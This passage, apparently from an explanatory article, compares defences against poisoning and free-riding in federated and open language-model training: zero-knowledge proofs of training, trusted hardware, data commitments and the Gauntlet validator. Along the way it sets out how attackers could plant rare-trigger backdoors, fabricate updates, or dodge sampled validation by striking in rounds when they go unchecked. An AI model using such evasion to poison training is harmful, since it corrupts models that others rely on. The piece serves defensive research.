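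Like an attacker who makes pictures to imitate a malicious gradient, the forger performs an honest calculation on data designed to produce a chosen result. Defenders could respond by making forgery take more computation than training, which would satisfy the definition. That would deter a thief who wants to save computation, but a poisoner may be willing to use more than an honest participant does.

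### Proving training without revealing the data

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer doesn't have to show anyone the data. The trainer commits to the data and the finished weights, then proves that running a public algorithm on that data produces those weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the algorithm doesn't stay secret, and that most early work dealt with simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees.

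Proving training is much harder than proving a single prediction. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often uses randomness, and carries its state from each step to the next. The proof has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update at every step. Kaizen, a 2024 system, made progress by combining the proofs of many steps, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still needs about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, an image network. The paper also cites a proof of differentially private training that can take around 100 hours on CIFAR-10.

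A federated participant has to prove only its own part of each round, not a whole training run. If ten hospitals trained VGG-11 for 1,000 rounds with one step per round, each would need about 250 hours to produce its proofs, which is slow but not unreasonable for a medical model. With 30 local steps per round, as in Covenant-72B, each hospital would need seven and a half hours to prove a single round, even for VGG-11.

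Liang and colleagues consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every backward pass of a large language model. Instead, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor chooses some text, and the trainer proves the committed model's loss on it. Because the auditor chooses the text only after the weights are committed, the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it.

The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and an auditor could verify it in under half a second. These figures are for passages of 512 tokens and cover only the main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately. Neither time depends on how long training lasted, because the proof doesn't cover training. A poisoned model passes as long as its loss on the chosen text is acceptable, so the auditor would find a backdoor only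 by choosing text that triggers it.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, and a server can check the signature. If the program is the prescribed training code, the server has evidence that the update is not fabricated. This usually adds far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor runs the code directly.

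The evidence is reliable only if the manufacturer can be trusted and the hardware resists tampering. Researchers have repeatedly broken into such protected areas, and a participant who owns the machine has physical access and plenty of time. The program also takes its data from outside the protected area, so an attacker can run genuine training code on mislabelled pictures.

Trusted hardware on the server could be more useful against fabricated updates. Participants would encrypt their updates for a protected program, which would filter the individual updates with a median or Krum and release only the result. The operator would never see an individual update. This would resolve the conflict between filtering and secure aggregation without requiring participants to prove anything, but the filter would still have all its other weaknesses.

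### What a poisoner loses

If a sound proof of training took little compute, the attacker could send only updates that the prescribed procedure can produce from some data. These are the reachable gradients when there is one local step, or the changes that several honest steps can produce when there are more.

In linear regression, proof of honest computation doesn't exclude any gradient, because some example could produce each one, so the proof must also cover the data. If inputs and labels must lie between −1 and 1 and the model's weight is 0.5, the prediction error can't exceed 1.5, and neither can the gradient. The server also needs to limit how many examples each participant can count, because the participant's weight in the average may depend on that number.

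The table assumes that participants prove these limits too. In the last column, they commit to all their data before training starts.

| Attack | Proof of length | Proof of training, new data allowed | Proof of training, data fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update multiplied by 100 | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Fabricated update of ordinary length | Accepts it | Attacker must find data that imitate it | Attacker must find such data without knowing future weights |
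| Pictures made for the current weights | Accepts it | Accepts it | Stops it |
| Honest training on mislabelled rare inputs | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Free-rider's copy of an earlier update | Accepts it | Stops it | Stops it |

The training method determines how much the attacker loses by having to imitate a vector with data. In the experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues, a proof of training would have prevented most of the damage with the Adam optimiser, where pictures did far less harm than fabricated gradients. It would often have failed to protect the model under ordinary gradient descent with a plain mean, where pictures imitating *A Little Is Enough* made training diverge in most runs.

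If participants had to commit to their data before training, an attacker couldn't make new pictures for each set of weights. The server would also have to choose the batches at random, or the attacker could still steer training through the order of its examples. But a phone keyboard learns from what people have typed recently, which they can't commit to before training begins. As a compromise, the server could accept only data committed at least a week earlier, so the attacker would have to guess the weights a week ahead.

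For simple models even this may not help much, because the equivalence theorem by Farhadkhani and colleagues also covers datasets prepared in advance. Limiting the number of examples would probably protect more than the proof itself, since the attacker needs many examples if each one has to look normal.

Free-riders would lose the most, because they would have to do the training to prove that they had done it. They could still train on worthless data, but they would no longer save any computation. Running fake accounts would also take a lot more computation. In the main PoisonedFL tests, the server chose about 24 fake participants per round. At 15 minutes per proof, one machine would need about six hours to produce their proofs for a single round.

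Committed data would also give an auditor something to examine, because a proven update, unlike a fabricated one, is always computed from at least one example. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a trainer commits to its data and weights and later answers an auditor's questions about them with further proofs. An auditor could ask, for instance, how many pictures of green cars are labeled "bird", but would have to know what to ask.

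### Checks in open language-model runs

In open language-model training, inspection doesn't conflict with privacy, because the organisers assign public text and can read every update. They could therefore check a participant's work by repeating it, without any cryptography. But repeating everyone's work would require as much hardware as the participants contribute.

Templar AI's runs instead use a system called Gauntlet, which scores updates by how much they lower the loss. According to *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, a validator first runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether it is online and working from the current model.

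Lidin and colleagues explain that the validator in Covenant-72B measures the effect on the loss for only a subset of participants in each round. It keeps a long-term ranking with OpenSkill, a rating system like those used for competitive games, so that a lucky or unlucky sample doesn't decide who contributes. The combined score determines whose updates enter the average.

Gauntlet tests whether an update is useful, regardless of how the participant produced it. By this standard, a fabricated update deserves its score if it lowers the loss, and a useless one should score badly however much work went into it. This suits a system that pays for results. Gauntlet also works at a far larger scale than zero-knowledge proofs of training can, because the validator only has to run the model forward on a few passages.

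The comparison between assigned and other text makes simple copying risky, but a free-rider might get around it by adding a little training to a copied update. Suppose the copied update lowers the loss by 0.010 on both kinds of text, and the free-rider trains for one step on its assigned text, which lowers the loss there by another 0.001. The update now helps slightly more on the assigned text, as an honest one should, although the free-rider has done one step instead of 30. The small sample of text may be too noisy to show this difference every time, but the long-term ranking would average out some of the noise.

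A backdoor is harder to catch. If it responds to a phrase that appears once in a million passages, a small sample will almost never contain the phrase. The attacker can also measure the loss on public text beforehand and adjust the update until it scores well. Because the validator examines only some participants each round, a participant that has earned a high rating through honest work may be able to send a harmful update in a round when it isn't examined, although rescaling would limit the update's effect.

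*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* reports that the run with 1.2 billion weights produced a model that was competitive for the number of training steps. This is good evidence that enough useful updates got through, but it provides little information about deliberate poisoning. The organisers could test this directly by entering their own participants who cheat in known ways, and publishing how many of the cheaters' updates the validator accepted.

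The organisers could combine the scores with occasional recomputation. If they repeated 5% of the updates, chosen at random after submission, a free-rider who cheated in every round would have a 95% chance of being caught within 60 rounds. Losing its accumulated payments could then cost it more than it saved by cheating. But an attacker who needs only one round to plant a backdoor would escape the check 95% of the time. To exclude fabricated updates altogether, the organisers would have to recompute every update before adding it to the model.
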